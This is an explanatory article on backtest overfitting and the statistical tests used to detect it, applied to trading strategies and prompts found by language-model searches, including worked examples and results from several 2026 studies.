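*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a free online tool that searches for the best calendar rule on random prices. In one example, the selected rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the selection data and −0.18 on the held-out data. In another, the selected rule had a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of only 0.37 and a held-out Sharpe ratio of −0.23, so the DSR test would have correctly rejected it.

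### Bootstrap tests of the best candidate

The economist Halbert White proposed a test in 2000, the Reality Check, that avoids counting trials altogether. It starts from a table of every candidate's returns, minus those of a benchmark such as the market index:

1. Shift each column so that its average is zero. In this artificial record, no candidate beats the benchmark.
2. Draw random stretches of rows, with repeats allowed, until they make up a history as long as the original.
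3. Record the average return of the best candidate in that history.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose best candidate did at least as well as the real winner.

The analyst draws whole rows, so candidates whose results moved together in the real record also move together in the artificial ones. A thousand near-copies of one rule therefore add little to the expected best score.

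White's test can miss a real winner when the table contains very poor candidates. The shift in step 1 makes them as good as the benchmark, and if their returns are volatile, they may often produce the best artificial score. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, reduces this problem by scaling each candidate's result by its standard error and not raising clearly poor candidates to the level of the benchmark. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), Romano and Wolf then extended the approach to identify every strategy that beats the benchmark, not only the best one. The paper adds that a strategy can pass all of these tests and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when another backtesting program runs it.

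### Higher hurdles for t-statistics

Academic researchers usually test a result with a t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. For a strategy's returns above the riskless rate, it is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The traditional threshold is about 2, and a worthless strategy lands beyond it, in one direction or the other, 5 per cent of the time. A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over four years or 0.5 over sixteen.

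Hundreds of papers claim to have found factors that predict which stocks will do well. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *...and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, estimated how the threshold for statistical significance should have risen as tests accumulated from 1967 onwards. They concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false.

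The article *Backtesting* applies similar corrections to individual strategies. It converts the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic and adjusts it for the number of tests. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over four years has a t-statistic of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.0027. After 100 tests, the adjusted p-value is 0.27, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.55.

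A t-statistic hurdle of 3.0 is not always high enough. Under the Bonferroni correction, it is enough for about 18 tests, while 1,000 tests would require 4.1. The correction is strict, especially when candidates overlap, but a fixed hurdle makes no allowance for an unusually large search.

Later work changed how researchers choose the hurdle. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) sets it to achieve either a chosen *false discovery rate* (the share of accepted findings that are false) or a chosen ratio of missed discoveries to false ones. A higher hurdle accepts fewer worthless strategies but rejects more good ones, and an investor may care about both errors.

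Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026), in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, derive a lower bound for valid hurdles without assuming how many tests researchers have run in total. Based on this bound, they recommend a t-statistic of at least 3.0. They also recommend the *local* false discovery rate, which is the probability that a finding with a particular t-statistic is false. The ordinary false discovery rate averages over all findings above the hurdle, so it understates this probability for findings that barely pass.

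| Method | Question it addresses | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| PBO | Does the top scorer tend to stay in the upper half on other data? | Full returns of every candidate |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Is the winner's Sharpe ratio higher than the best that luck would produce? | The winner's returns, and the effective number and spread of the trials |
| Minimum backtest length | How much data does a search of this size require? | The number of independent trials and a chosen Sharpe ratio |
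| Reality Check and Hansen's refinement | Does the best candidate beat a benchmark? | Full returns of every candidate and of the benchmark |
| t-statistic hurdle | Is a reported finding strong enough, given how many others researchers have tested? | The t-statistic and a choice of acceptable error |

PBO and the DSR can disagree, because PBO depends on how the winner ranks against the other strategies, while the DSR depends on the level of its Sharpe ratio. In one of Gençay's searches, PBO was 0.01 because the winner reliably beat the other strategies, most of which were unprofitable, but its DSR was 0.86, below the 0.95 standard. Conversely, twenty equally good strategies with true Sharpe ratios of 1.5 and ten years of independent returns would have an expected PBO of about 0.5, but the winner's DSR would be above 0.99.

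### How much do results shrink?

The most direct evidence comes from tracking strategies after their backtests ended. Thomas Wiecki and colleagues compared backtests with later results for 888 algorithms that users wrote on Quantopian, an online trading platform. The backtested Sharpe ratio was a very poor predictor of later performance. Antti Suhonen and colleagues studied strategies that investment banks sold to clients and found that Sharpe ratios typically fell by well over half when the strategies went live.

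Published stock predictors have held up better. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff rebuilt 97 of them and measured the return from buying the stocks each predictor favoured and betting against those it disfavoured. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) reports that these returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the original data and publication, and about 50 per cent lower after publication.

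The first drop is the better guide to selection luck, because the effect of luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends. The further decline probably reflects investors trading on what they had read. Some investors may have learned of a predictor before publication, in which case luck explains less than 26 per cent. The estimate also has a standard error of about ten percentage points, and Chen and Zimmermann put the possible share of luck anywhere from zero to 46 per cent.

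### The dispute over replication

Chen and Zimmermann argue that selection luck is a small problem for these predictors. They rebuilt 207 predictors from 140 papers and obtained, on average, the same t-statistics as the original authors. Of these, 74 had t-statistics above 4, a level that a worthless predictor reaches about once in 16,000 tries. Researchers would have needed more than a million independent attempts to produce all 74 by luck.

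They estimate the luck more precisely by fitting a model in which true returns vary across predictors and journals publish only predictors with t-statistics above 2. The published t-statistics are so widely spread that true returns must have a standard deviation of about three standard errors. The share of a t-statistic due to luck is then $1/(1+3^2)$, or 10 per cent. Other teams' models give estimates of 10 to 15 per cent of the original returns.

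Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own model gives a similar result. When Chen and Zimmermann simulated it, luck accounted for 13 per cent of the average published t-statistic, and about 6 per cent of published predictors were false. The false discovery rate was 8.8 per cent with the traditional hurdle of 1.96, and a hurdle of 2.3 lowered it to 5 per cent. The hurdle of 3.0 comes from requiring a rate of 1 per cent. Most of the findings it newly rejects are true in the model, so it is accurate to call them "insignificant" but not false.

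Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, also find that most factors replicate. They sort the factors into 13 themes and show that these factors work in new data from 93 countries. Their Bayesian model estimates the factors jointly, so having many factors can strengthen the evidence instead of weakening it. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* puts their replication rate at 82 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in more pessimistic work.

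Part of that gap arises because the studies define failure differently. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported that most anomalies fail to replicate, but Chen and Zimmermann found that the original papers had clearly shown significance for only about 26 per cent of the strategies tested. A strategy that was never clearly shown to be significant can't fail to replicate in the usual sense.

Other researchers estimate a larger bias. *Modeling the Level of Snooping Bias in Asset Pricing Factors* (LeCompte) summarises a 2021 model by Harvey and Liu that implies cutting published returns by about a third. *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* (López de Prado and Fabozzi, 2026) objects to the method behind the optimistic estimates. It proves that in-sample statistics alone cannot determine the false discovery rate when the results come from search and selection. The same high t-statistics could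 come from many good ideas, or from fewer good ideas and a much larger hidden search.

This is a serious objection to models fitted only to published results, but it doesn't apply to McLean and Pontiff's later returns and is weaker against experiments that keep every result. Xuemin Yan and Lingling Zheng mechanically built 18,113 strategies from accounting data, and 30 per cent had t-statistics above 2 in either direction, six times the share expected by chance. Tarun Chordia and colleagues tried about two million strategies, giving more weight to large companies, and found that 10 to 20 per cent did the same. These are returns before trading costs, so they are better evidence that the patterns exist than that anyone could profit from them.

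The evidence for published predictors therefore favours the optimists, though the exact share of luck remains uncertain. Other searches may still need a large correction. Chen and Zimmermann's calculation uses the same ratio of merit to noise, $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, that determines how much of any winner's lead is real. The real share is nine tenths for their predictors, which have decades of data, but it was one fifth for the 100 strategies with four years of data and a true standard deviation of 0.25. Chen and Zimmermann also find signs of much more selection luck in attempts to predict the return of the whole stock market.

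A researcher who keeps all the trials can roughly estimate this ratio. Over four years, the Sharpe ratios of independent worthless strategies should have a spread of about 0.5. If the observed spread is also 0.5, luck can explain all of it. If it is 1.1, about four fifths of the variance comes from real differences between the strategies. Overlapping candidates share some of their noise, so luck alone would spread them less. The researcher has to estimate that smaller spread from their returns.

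## What does the calculation assume, and do AI searches meet the assumptions?

CSCV will produce a PBO from any table of numbers, but the result is meaningful only if the table meets five conditions. Bailey and colleagues state the first two. The other three follow from the definition of PBO or from the limitations they list.

1. Every candidate has a result in every row, and each row covers the same data for all candidates.
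2. The researcher can calculate the score on any subset of the rows.
3. The columns include every candidate that the researcher seriously tried.
4. The rows that test a candidate had no part in shaping it.
5. The rows resemble the data on which the winner will have to perform.

AI searches can usually supply complete, aligned rows. But a guided search breaks condition 4 because it develops its candidates using scores from the same rows that CSCV later treats as out-of-sample.

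### Test items as rows

In most AI searches, the natural table has a row for each test item, such as a question or a coding task, and a column for each candidate. An entry is 1 if the candidate solved the item and 0 if it didn't. A candidate's accuracy is the average of its column, so the researcher can calculate it on any half of the items.

This kind of splitting suits independent items better than trading days, which have an order that splitting disturbs. Hu and Tang model a selection set as independent draws from one population of tasks. If that is accurate, the items have no order to preserve, and the researcher can shuffle them and split them anywhere. But real benchmark items are not perfectly independent. Questions about the same document tend to be easy or hard together, so they belong in the same block.

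Using the same items for every candidate also reduces the noise in comparisons. Two versions of a prompt mostly get the same items right, and only the items on which they differ affect the comparison. In Hu and Tang's runs, the difference in score between a rewritten prompt and the one it would replace had a variance of about 0.03 to 0.2 per item, which gives a standard error of 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points on 100 items. If two candidates had 50 per cent accuracy and unrelated errors, the standard error would be about 7 points.

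Some searches leave gaps in the table to save money. Hu and Tang note that GEPA, a program that evolves prompts, tries each proposal on a small batch of items before scoring it on the full validation set. DGM and HGM, two systems in which coding agents modify themselves, also test agents on progressively larger sets of tasks. To use CSCV on such a search, a researcher must either fill in the missing scores or leave out the candidates that failed early, which changes the ranks of the others.

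Small benchmarks also produce ties. With 16 items, each half has eight, so accuracy on each half can take only nine values. Trading strategies hardly ever earn exactly the same return, and Bailey and colleagues give no rule for ties, but a benchmark researcher needs one.

Some AI scores are not calculated from rows of data. *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to evolve trading code, and contrasts it with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which worked on problems with exact or nearly exact scores, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices. A correct method that needs fewer multiplications is better, and its score has no sampling error, so there is no selection luck for PBO to detect.

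When an agent learns by rewriting its prompt as it trades, its column should contain the returns it earned under the prompt it had at the time. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can't take a prompt revised with later feedback and replay it on earlier dates as if it had already existed. For example, if an agent rewrites its prompt every month in response to its results, and the researcher runs December's prompt from January onwards, the column contains information from the future.

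### Missing trials and missing markets

Bailey and colleagues warn that hiding trials makes PBO too low, because the winner is then ranked against only some of its competitors. Software can help by recording every candidate automatically. But Xu and colleagues say the record should also include revisions made after looking at the returns and decisions about when to stop. They add that a log can't recover exploration from before it began. If a developer tried 30 prompts by hand and then started a search from the best one, the search's log would be missing those 30 trials.

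No calculation can check condition 5 from the table alone. If the whole record comes from one kind of market, PBO can't reveal that a strategy works only in that kind. A benchmark has the same limit if its items differ from the tasks users will bring.

### The rule for guided searches

For guided searches, Bailey and colleagues say to include only the solution each search converges on in the calculation. They give this rule alongside a warning against adding candidates that are bound to fail, since most early steps of a search are far worse than its result. They write that the procedure assesses a choice "among feasible strategy configurations".

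A researcher who runs 50 separate searches therefore gets 50 columns, even if each search scored thousands of candidates. One evolutionary run gives a single column, with nothing to rank it against. Software that applied the formula to that column would report a PBO of 100 per cent for any strategy, because ranking first out of one gives a relative rank of one half and a logit of zero.

Dividing a run into several populations does not necessarily provide more columns. MadEvolve, for example, divides its programs into populations called islands, but the best program on each island is not a separate outcome. The islands are parts of one search, because programs migrate between them and the language model sees the best program found on any island when it writes a new one.

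Repeating a small search is affordable. Gençay reports that a search over 100 trading strategies cost about \$1.80 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and \$6.80 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, so 50 searches would cost roughly \$90 or \$340. A laboratory that spends its whole budget on one long run cannot afford to repeat it.

Gençay does not follow the rule in his own calculations. He enters every strategy in the trial ledger as a column, so the number of columns equals the number of trials. This shows how large the search was, but it also includes the steps that Bailey and colleagues wanted to exclude.

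### A search that passes on pure noise

PBO can fail badly when the table includes a search's intermediate steps. Suppose, for example, that a strategy is either long (betting on a rise) or short (betting on a fall) in each of 16 blocks, and the market's returns are pure noise. A hill-climbing search goes through the blocks in order, flips the position in each, and keeps the flip only if the total return goes up.

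Four blocks are enough to see what happens. Let the market's returns be 3, −2, 1 and −4.

| Candidate | Positions | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long in every block | 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Start |
| B | A with block 1 flipped | −3 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −8 | No |
| C | A with block 2 flipped | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 2 | Yes |
| D | C with block 3 flipped | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 0 | No |
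| E | C with block 4 flipped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Yes |

A flip raises the total only if the strategy was losing money in that block, so the final candidate, E, makes money in every block. No other candidate beats it in any block, so E has the highest score on every possible half of the data, sometimes tied with an earlier candidate. If ties go to the later candidate, E ranks first on every in-sample half and every out-of-sample half, so PBO is zero.

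The same is true with 16 blocks, and with or without the rejected candidates in the table. (If ties go to a random candidate instead, PBO is about 5 per cent for a search that kept eight flips, with only the kept candidates in the table.) But E has no true edge and would earn nothing on average on new data, because its positions only match the direction of the noise in each block.

CSCV tests only the final choice among candidates, and here the search had already used both halves of the data to develop them. E does well in the out-of-sample blocks because the search used the returns in those blocks to set E's positions.

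The result would be different if the researcher had listed all 65,536 possible combinations of positions before seeing any data. The best combination on the full record would still be the one that profits in every block. But in each split, the 256 combinations with the right positions in all eight in-sample blocks would tie for first place. In the other eight blocks, they cover every possible set of positions, from all right to all wrong. If ties are broken at random, the winner falls below the median about half the time and PBO is about 50 per cent, which is correct for noise.

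The same strategy, selected on the same data, thus gets a PBO of 50 per cent or zero depending on how the researcher found it. The full list contains many strategies that fit one half of the data and fail in the other, which is how the calculation detects luck. The hill-climb produces few such strategies because it scored each flip by the total over both halves.

Entering only converged results, as Bailey and colleagues' rule requires, would not fix this. Suppose the researcher runs the hill-climb 50 times from different starting positions, and one run finishes while the other 49 stop early. The finished run profits in every block, so it beats or ties with the others on every half, and PBO is zero again. The rule removes weak earlier versions from the table, but the search still used all 16 blocks to choose the positions in each remaining column. PBO measures only the overfitting that comes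 from choosing among finished strategies, and in a guided search most of the overfitting can happen earlier, while the search is building each one.

Human researchers can break condition 4 too. Bailey and colleagues object to a single held-out period because researchers already know what worked in it. The same objection applies to CSCV, because a researcher who knows the whole history can build that knowledge into every column. A guided search does this systematically and much faster.

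Rerunning the whole search on each in-sample half would restore the separation. Another solution is to test each candidate only on data that arrives after its creation. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) builds a test that works this way. Earlier results may influence which rule an agent proposes, but they can't count as evidence for it, and any change to the rule creates a new candidate that starts without evidence. The test's guarantee against false discoveries holds even if the candidates are correlated and the agent bases them on past results.

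This principle doesn't work directly with CSCV, because if each column began only after its candidate was created, later candidates would have shorter columns and the rows would no longer align. A guided search on a fixed record therefore can't give CSCV both complete columns and untouched test data.

### How the choice of columns changes PBO

Even when candidates have real merit, PBO depends heavily on which ones the researcher includes in the table. Suppose a search quickly finds a good design and then produces variations that are all equally good. The variations rank randomly against each other on any half of the data, but they always beat the weak designs from the start of the search. If the two halves are independent, the expected PBO depends only on how many candidates of each kind are in the table.

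| Good late candidates | Weak early candidates | Expected PBO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 100 | 20 | 40% |

The selected design has the same true quality in every row, but PBO changes with the other candidates in the pool. Adding 20 weak ancestors lowers PBO from 50 per cent to zero, because the winner then ranks in the upper half even when it comes last among the good candidates. Adding 80 more variations of the good design raises PBO to 40 per cent. Bailey and colleagues concede that adding similar variations can have this effect.

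Weak competitors also explain why the PBO was only 0.01 in Gençay's search, even though the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on the held-out data. The PBO from a complete search log may therefore be low only because the search began with weak designs, or high because it ended with many similar designs, any of which would be a reasonable choice.

A researcher could avoid part of this problem by deciding before the search which candidates will be eligible, for example only those from the final generation. The researcher then couldn't choose columns to produce a convenient figure, but the search would still have used all the rows to shape the eligible candidates.

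### Do related trials make luck less of a problem?

Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that the usual luck calculation is too strict for evolutionary searches. It estimates the best score among many worthless strategies by assuming that trials are independent, but in MadEvolve each candidate builds on earlier ones. If the trials were perfectly correlated, their scores would be identical, and running more of them would not raise the best score. The researchers conclude that an evolutionary search should produce less spurious performance than the same number of independent trials.

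This is right for candidates that are merely similar. Gençay estimates that about 100 trials in his searches amounted to 6 to 8 independent return streams. If all the strategies are worthless, that lowers the expected best score from about 2.5 standard errors above zero to 1.3 or 1.4.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) provides the best support for the argument. They compared 66 models that classify photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. They proved that such similarity limits overfitting, and calculated that it allows researchers to test about four times as many models on the same images with the same guarantee of accuracy. They also found high similarity among the models in a large automated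 search over neural networks.

But that calculation applies to models chosen without looking at the test results. An evolutionary search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, which can let luck inflate the scores much more. According to Mania and colleagues, if a researcher chooses $k$ models independently of $n$ test items, the largest error in their scores is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If each choice can depend on earlier results, the error can be as large as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the guarantee for dependent choices as exponentially worse in $k$. For the 335 trials in one of MadEvolve's calculations, the error bound for dependent choices is about 7.6 times the bound for independent ones, ignoring constants.

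In the hill-climb, for example, the average size of a pure-noise block's return, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations. The search gains this amount in all 16 blocks, for a total of $16 \times 0.8 = 12.8$ block standard deviations. The total for a random set of positions has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the final candidate is 3.2 standard errors above zero. Over four years of data, that is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6.

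The hill-climb reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 after 17 scorings, including the starting candidate. The best of 17 independent worthless strategies would average 0.9, and it would take more than 800 of them to raise that average to 1.6. If the same four years were split into 64 shorter blocks, the hill-climb would reach about 3.2 after 65 scorings, while the best of 65 independent worthless strategies would average 1.2.

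Yet the hill-climb's candidates are closely correlated, because each kept candidate differs from the last in a single block. One common formula for the effective number of trials is $N/(1+(N-1)\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between candidates. If the search kept eight flips, the nine successive designs count as only 1.6 independent trials. A correction based on correlation would be far too lenient here, because correlation measures how similar the candidates are, not whether the search used their scores to accumulate chance gains one block at a time.

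Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, give a similar example from ordinary data analysis. A scientist tests whether each of many features predicts an outcome, when none of them does. Each shows a weak positive or negative association by chance. The scientist then combines all the features into one predictor, giving each the sign of its association in the data. With 100 features and 100 observations, the combined predictor's association with the outcome would be about eight standard errors above zero, after only 101 tests. Nakkiran and Błasiok show that a correction for 101 hypotheses fixed in advance would fail badly. They add that the problem remains even if the scientist tests each hypothesis on a different random subset of the data.

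Real searches are probably less extreme than either example. The hill-climb works well because it can change the position in one block without affecting any other. A trading rule based on recent price changes, for example, can't do that, but code with enough special cases can, and so can a prompt with separate instructions for each type of question. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study analysts who can't fully use what they have learned, for example because they rely mostly on recent results. They derive guarantees that range from the independent case to the worst case, depending on how limited the analyst is. Evolutionary searches plausibly belong somewhere in that range, but the number of trials and their correlations aren't enough to determine where.

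The risk of overfitting also depends on the amount of data. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so even a search that exploits its earlier scores can gain only a little from each score. MadEvolve selected its trading strategies on 366 days of data. The fact that image benchmarks have remained reliable after many trials is therefore only weak evidence that searches on short market histories avoid overfitting.

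Kvasiuk and colleagues also compare their result with what luck alone could produce. In 335 independent draws around the starting strategy's profit, the best should be at most about 3.4 standard deviations above it. The evolved strategy was 103 standard deviations above. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the standard deviation is that of the starting strategy, and the evolved code could take larger positions. Ignoring the effect of larger orders on prices, multiplying every position in the starting strategy by ten would put its profit 43 standard deviations above the original without any gain in skill.

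So the independence argument does not show that the usual luck calculation is conservative for an evolutionary search. Kvasiuk and colleagues' better evidence is the evolved strategy's profit on held-out data, because that test is valid no matter how the search's trials depended on one another.

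## What happened when trading strategies found by AI were put through these tests?

In 2026, several researchers let language models search for trading strategies and then scored the winners on market data not used in the search. Most winners did much worse on the new data. The tests from finance flagged some failures and missed others, and in several studies the held-out period was too short to show whether a strategy was bad or just unlucky.

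### An agent with a complete ledger

Gençay, an independent researcher, ran the most thorough of these experiments. His agent builds each strategy from a list of approved parts, such as a stock's momentum over the past year, a formula for combining signals, and a rule for turning the result into holdings, instead of writing code. The software checks each part as the agent adds it, and none of the available parts uses future prices. It then scores the finished strategy on the selection data and records the result in a trial ledger, so the DSR uses the true number of trials. The checks also help the agent propose valid strategies. In the main run, 99 of the 100 strategies that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed were valid, while an earlier version without such checks had all 60 of its proposals rejected.

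He tested the agent in two markets. The first contained 453 large US stocks, of which the agent could trade the 200 with the highest recent trading volume. He used data from 2017 to 2021 for selection and held out 2022 to 2025. The second contained 39 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. These funds covered stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin. He used data from 2007 to 2016 for selection and held out 2017 to 2025. The simulations included commissions, spreads, the cost of moving the price, and fees for borrowing shares.

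Gençay called a strategy "certified" only if it reached a DSR of 0.95 on the selection data and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio excluded zero. The set-up probably favoured the agent. The stock list was current, so it left out most companies that had failed during the period studied, and the language models may have been trained on text about some of the held-out years.

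### A winner that kept its rank and lost its edge

In the main run, GPT-4.1 wrote a new strategy each time, using one of twenty rotating hints such as momentum or low volatility. The ledger reached 102 trials, including a few comparison portfolios. The winning strategy bet against recent price moves, used trading volume as a second signal, and updated its holdings monthly. Its Sharpe ratio on the selection data was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

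The winner's original Sharpe ratio was 1.69, and the DSR threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 1.21. With five years of data, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, so the winner was only 1.07 standard errors above the threshold. Its DSR was therefore 0.86, too low to pass. On the held-out data, the winner's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, with a confidence interval from −0.80 to 1.14. That interval rules out the original 1.69 but not a modest real edge. The strategy earned 4.7 per cent over the four held-out years, while the equal-weight portfolio earned 40.8 per cent.

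Gençay explains that the PBO for this search was only 0.01 because the winning strategy kept its rank among mostly losing candidates, even though its absolute edge disappeared.

The spread of the scores fits this explanation. A threshold of 1.21 for 102 trials implies that the candidates' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Independent worthless strategies would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 over five years. Luck alone should have spread these candidates less than that, because they overlapped heavily. The 99 valid ones used only 22 distinct combinations of features. Some candidates were probably worse than others for lasting reasons, such as high trading costs, so a strategy that beat them in one part of the data could easily beat them in another. CSCV would also have missed a pattern that lasted until 2021 and then disappeared, because it had only the years 2017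 to 2021 to split.

The search in the fund experiment had 20 trials and a PBO of 0.80. The agent's best strategy fell from a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 on the selection data to −0.23 on the held-out data, losing 21 per cent over nine years. Gençay writes that PBO predicted this failure, but that claims too much, because PBO is about choosing the top scorer in the ledger, and the agent's strategy was not the top scorer. A standard momentum strategy that he had included for comparison scored higher, at 0.42, and gained 55 per cent on the held-out data. The PBO of 0.80 was a good reason to doubt the ranking of these 20 candidates, but it couldn't identify which of them would fail.

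He repeated the stock search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 on the selection data and −0.33 on the held-out data. Its DSR of 0.18 and PBO of 0.51 were both good reasons to reject it.

Five shorter runs with GPT-4.1, of 18 trials each, are harder to interpret. Each selected a strategy that trades when prices start to move unusually far. All five strategies made money on the held-out data, gaining 26 to 33 per cent with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but the test rejected them because their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. The test may have wrongly rejected five good strategies, but they did about as well as simply holding the stocks, since the equal-weight portfolio had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.60. Three of the five were also nearly identical, so this is closer to three results than five.

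### What passed, and what a profit proves

The strategy that Gençay planted to test for leakage had access to the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the selection data and 51.5 on the held-out data, and its DSR was 1.00. He left it out of the ledger to avoid distorting the threshold for the other strategies, so none of his published PBO figures includes it. Including it would have made PBO zero, because it would have ranked first in every half.

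Nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35, but a subtler leak, such as a news item dated a few hours too early, might add only 0.5 to the ratio and would be much harder to notice. His agent avoids the problem only to the extent that its approved parts are free of such leaks.

Passive portfolios show that the tests don't reject everything. In the stock experiment, the equal-weight portfolio had a DSR of 0.99 and a fund tracking the S&P 500 had 0.97. Over the four held-out years, their Sharpe ratios of 0.60 and 0.67 were only 1.2 and 1.3 standard errors above zero, too low to certify them. The passive portfolios passed in the fund experiment, which had nine held-out years.

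| Portfolio in the fund experiment | Sharpe ratio, selection data | Sharpe ratio, held-out data | 95% interval | Held-out return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 | 249% |
| All 39 funds equally | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 | 108% |
| Momentum strategy | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 | 55% |
| Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 | 23% |
| Agent's best strategy | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 | −21% |

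The portfolio with random weights earned 23 per cent on the held-out data, and its Sharpe ratio was higher than the momentum strategy's. Choosing weights at random takes no skill, but the held-out years included large rises in stocks and gold. A profit on new data is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it exceeds what a simple portfolio would have earned.

The confidence intervals are wide because even nine years is a short record for a moderately good strategy. The t-statistic grows only with the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs $(2/0.6)^2$, or about eleven years, to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. The momentum strategy reached only 1.5 in nine years, although similar strategies have worked in many earlier studies. Gençay says that failing certification doesn't show that a strategy has no edge. All the results come from one author's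 system and two language models.

### How much of the gain survived in other systems?

Kvasiuk and colleagues reported much larger gains with MadEvolve, the system that evolves trading code. They used it for simulated bitcoin trading, selected programs by their profit in 2024, and tested the winners on data from January to October 2025. In their most ambitious run, the search could change both the price forecasts and the trading rules. The winning program made \$1.85 million on the selection data and \$724,000 on the held-out data.

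The two periods lasted 366 and 283 days, so the totals exaggerate the drop. The winner's daily profit fell by about half, from about \$5,070 to \$2,560. The daily profit of the starting strategy, which the search had not yet changed, also fell, from \$226 to \$165, so part of the winner's drop probably came from a less favourable market. Dividing each winner's profit by that of the starting strategy over the same period removes much of this effect.

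| What the search could change | Profit relative to the start, selection data | Held-out data | Share of the multiple kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the position to aim for | 6.4 times | 5.8 times | 90% |
| Placement of orders | 27.0 times | 25.6 times | 95% |
| Both | 11.8 times | 10.1 times | 86% |
| Both, plus the forecasts | 22.3 times | 15.4 times | 69% |

By this measure, selection inflated the gains only modestly when the search could change only how to trade, and more when it could also change the forecasts. This makes sense because price forecasts are very noisy and offer more chance patterns to fit. With only four runs, though, the difference could have other causes.

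The multiples overstate the improvement in skill, because the evolved strategies traded 7 to 20 times as much. Kvasiuk and colleagues estimated what the starting strategy would have earned with its trades scaled up to the same volume. On the held-out data, the evolved strategies earned 1.2 to 2.9 times that amount. This is still a real gain within the simulation, supported by a rise in the held-out Sharpe ratio from 3.82 for the starting strategy to 5.65 for the most ambitious run.

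Stopping that run early could have left a losing strategy. From about program 109 until program 135, the program that scored best on the selection data would have lost money on the held-out data.

Changing only the forecasts produced a clearer reversal. The evolved forecasts predicted held-out returns better than the original ones, but with the trading rules unchanged, profit rose 2.5 times on the selection data and fell from \$47,000 to \$28,000 on the held-out data. After the researchers retuned the trading rules on the selection data, held-out profit was \$160,000 with the evolved forecasts and \$103,000 with the original ones.

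Another, simpler search used Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent. Its best strategy earned seven times the starting profit on both sets of data, but its held-out Sharpe ratio was 3.54, slightly worse than the starting strategy's. A second attempt with a slightly altered prompt raised profit by less than half. The outcome of a single search can evidently depend a lot on details that a paper might not mention.

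These profits are unlikely to carry over directly to a real exchange. The simulator fills an order completely whenever the market passes the order's price, and its price data merge several exchanges, creating patterns that no single exchange has. The held-out test has the same two flaws. As with the planted strategy, a search can exploit such flaws and pass every test that uses the same simulator. The researchers acknowledge this and present the work as a proof of concept.

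In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) show more clearly how well a ranking carries over to unseen data, because they report on a large group of candidates as well as the winner. Their language-model agents searched for signals in smaller Chinese stocks and produced 852 portfolios. The researchers ranked these on a period the agents could see during the search, then scored them on data the agents never saw.

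The top portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.98 in the ranking period and 0.25 on the held-out data. The median held-out ratio was 0.26 for the top five, 0.48 for the top ten, 0.71 for the top twenty and −0.23 for all 852. The ranking was useful for avoiding bad portfolios but much less useful for finding the best one. The rank correlation between the two periods was 0.19. In the simple model of merit and luck, a correlation of about 0.2 between two equally noisy scores means that about a fifth of a winner's lead comes from merit.

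Li and colleagues also calculated that luck alone would give the best of 852 trials a Sharpe ratio of 1.36. All of the top twenty portfolios scored higher, and the researchers take this as a sign that the group was not pure noise. But 47 portfolios exceeded 1.36, far too many if the average portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of zero, as the formula assumes. If the scores formed a bell curve, the average must have been about 0.7. The best of 852 lucky draws around that average would score about 2.0, almost exactly what the top portfolio scored, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the top twenty from luck.

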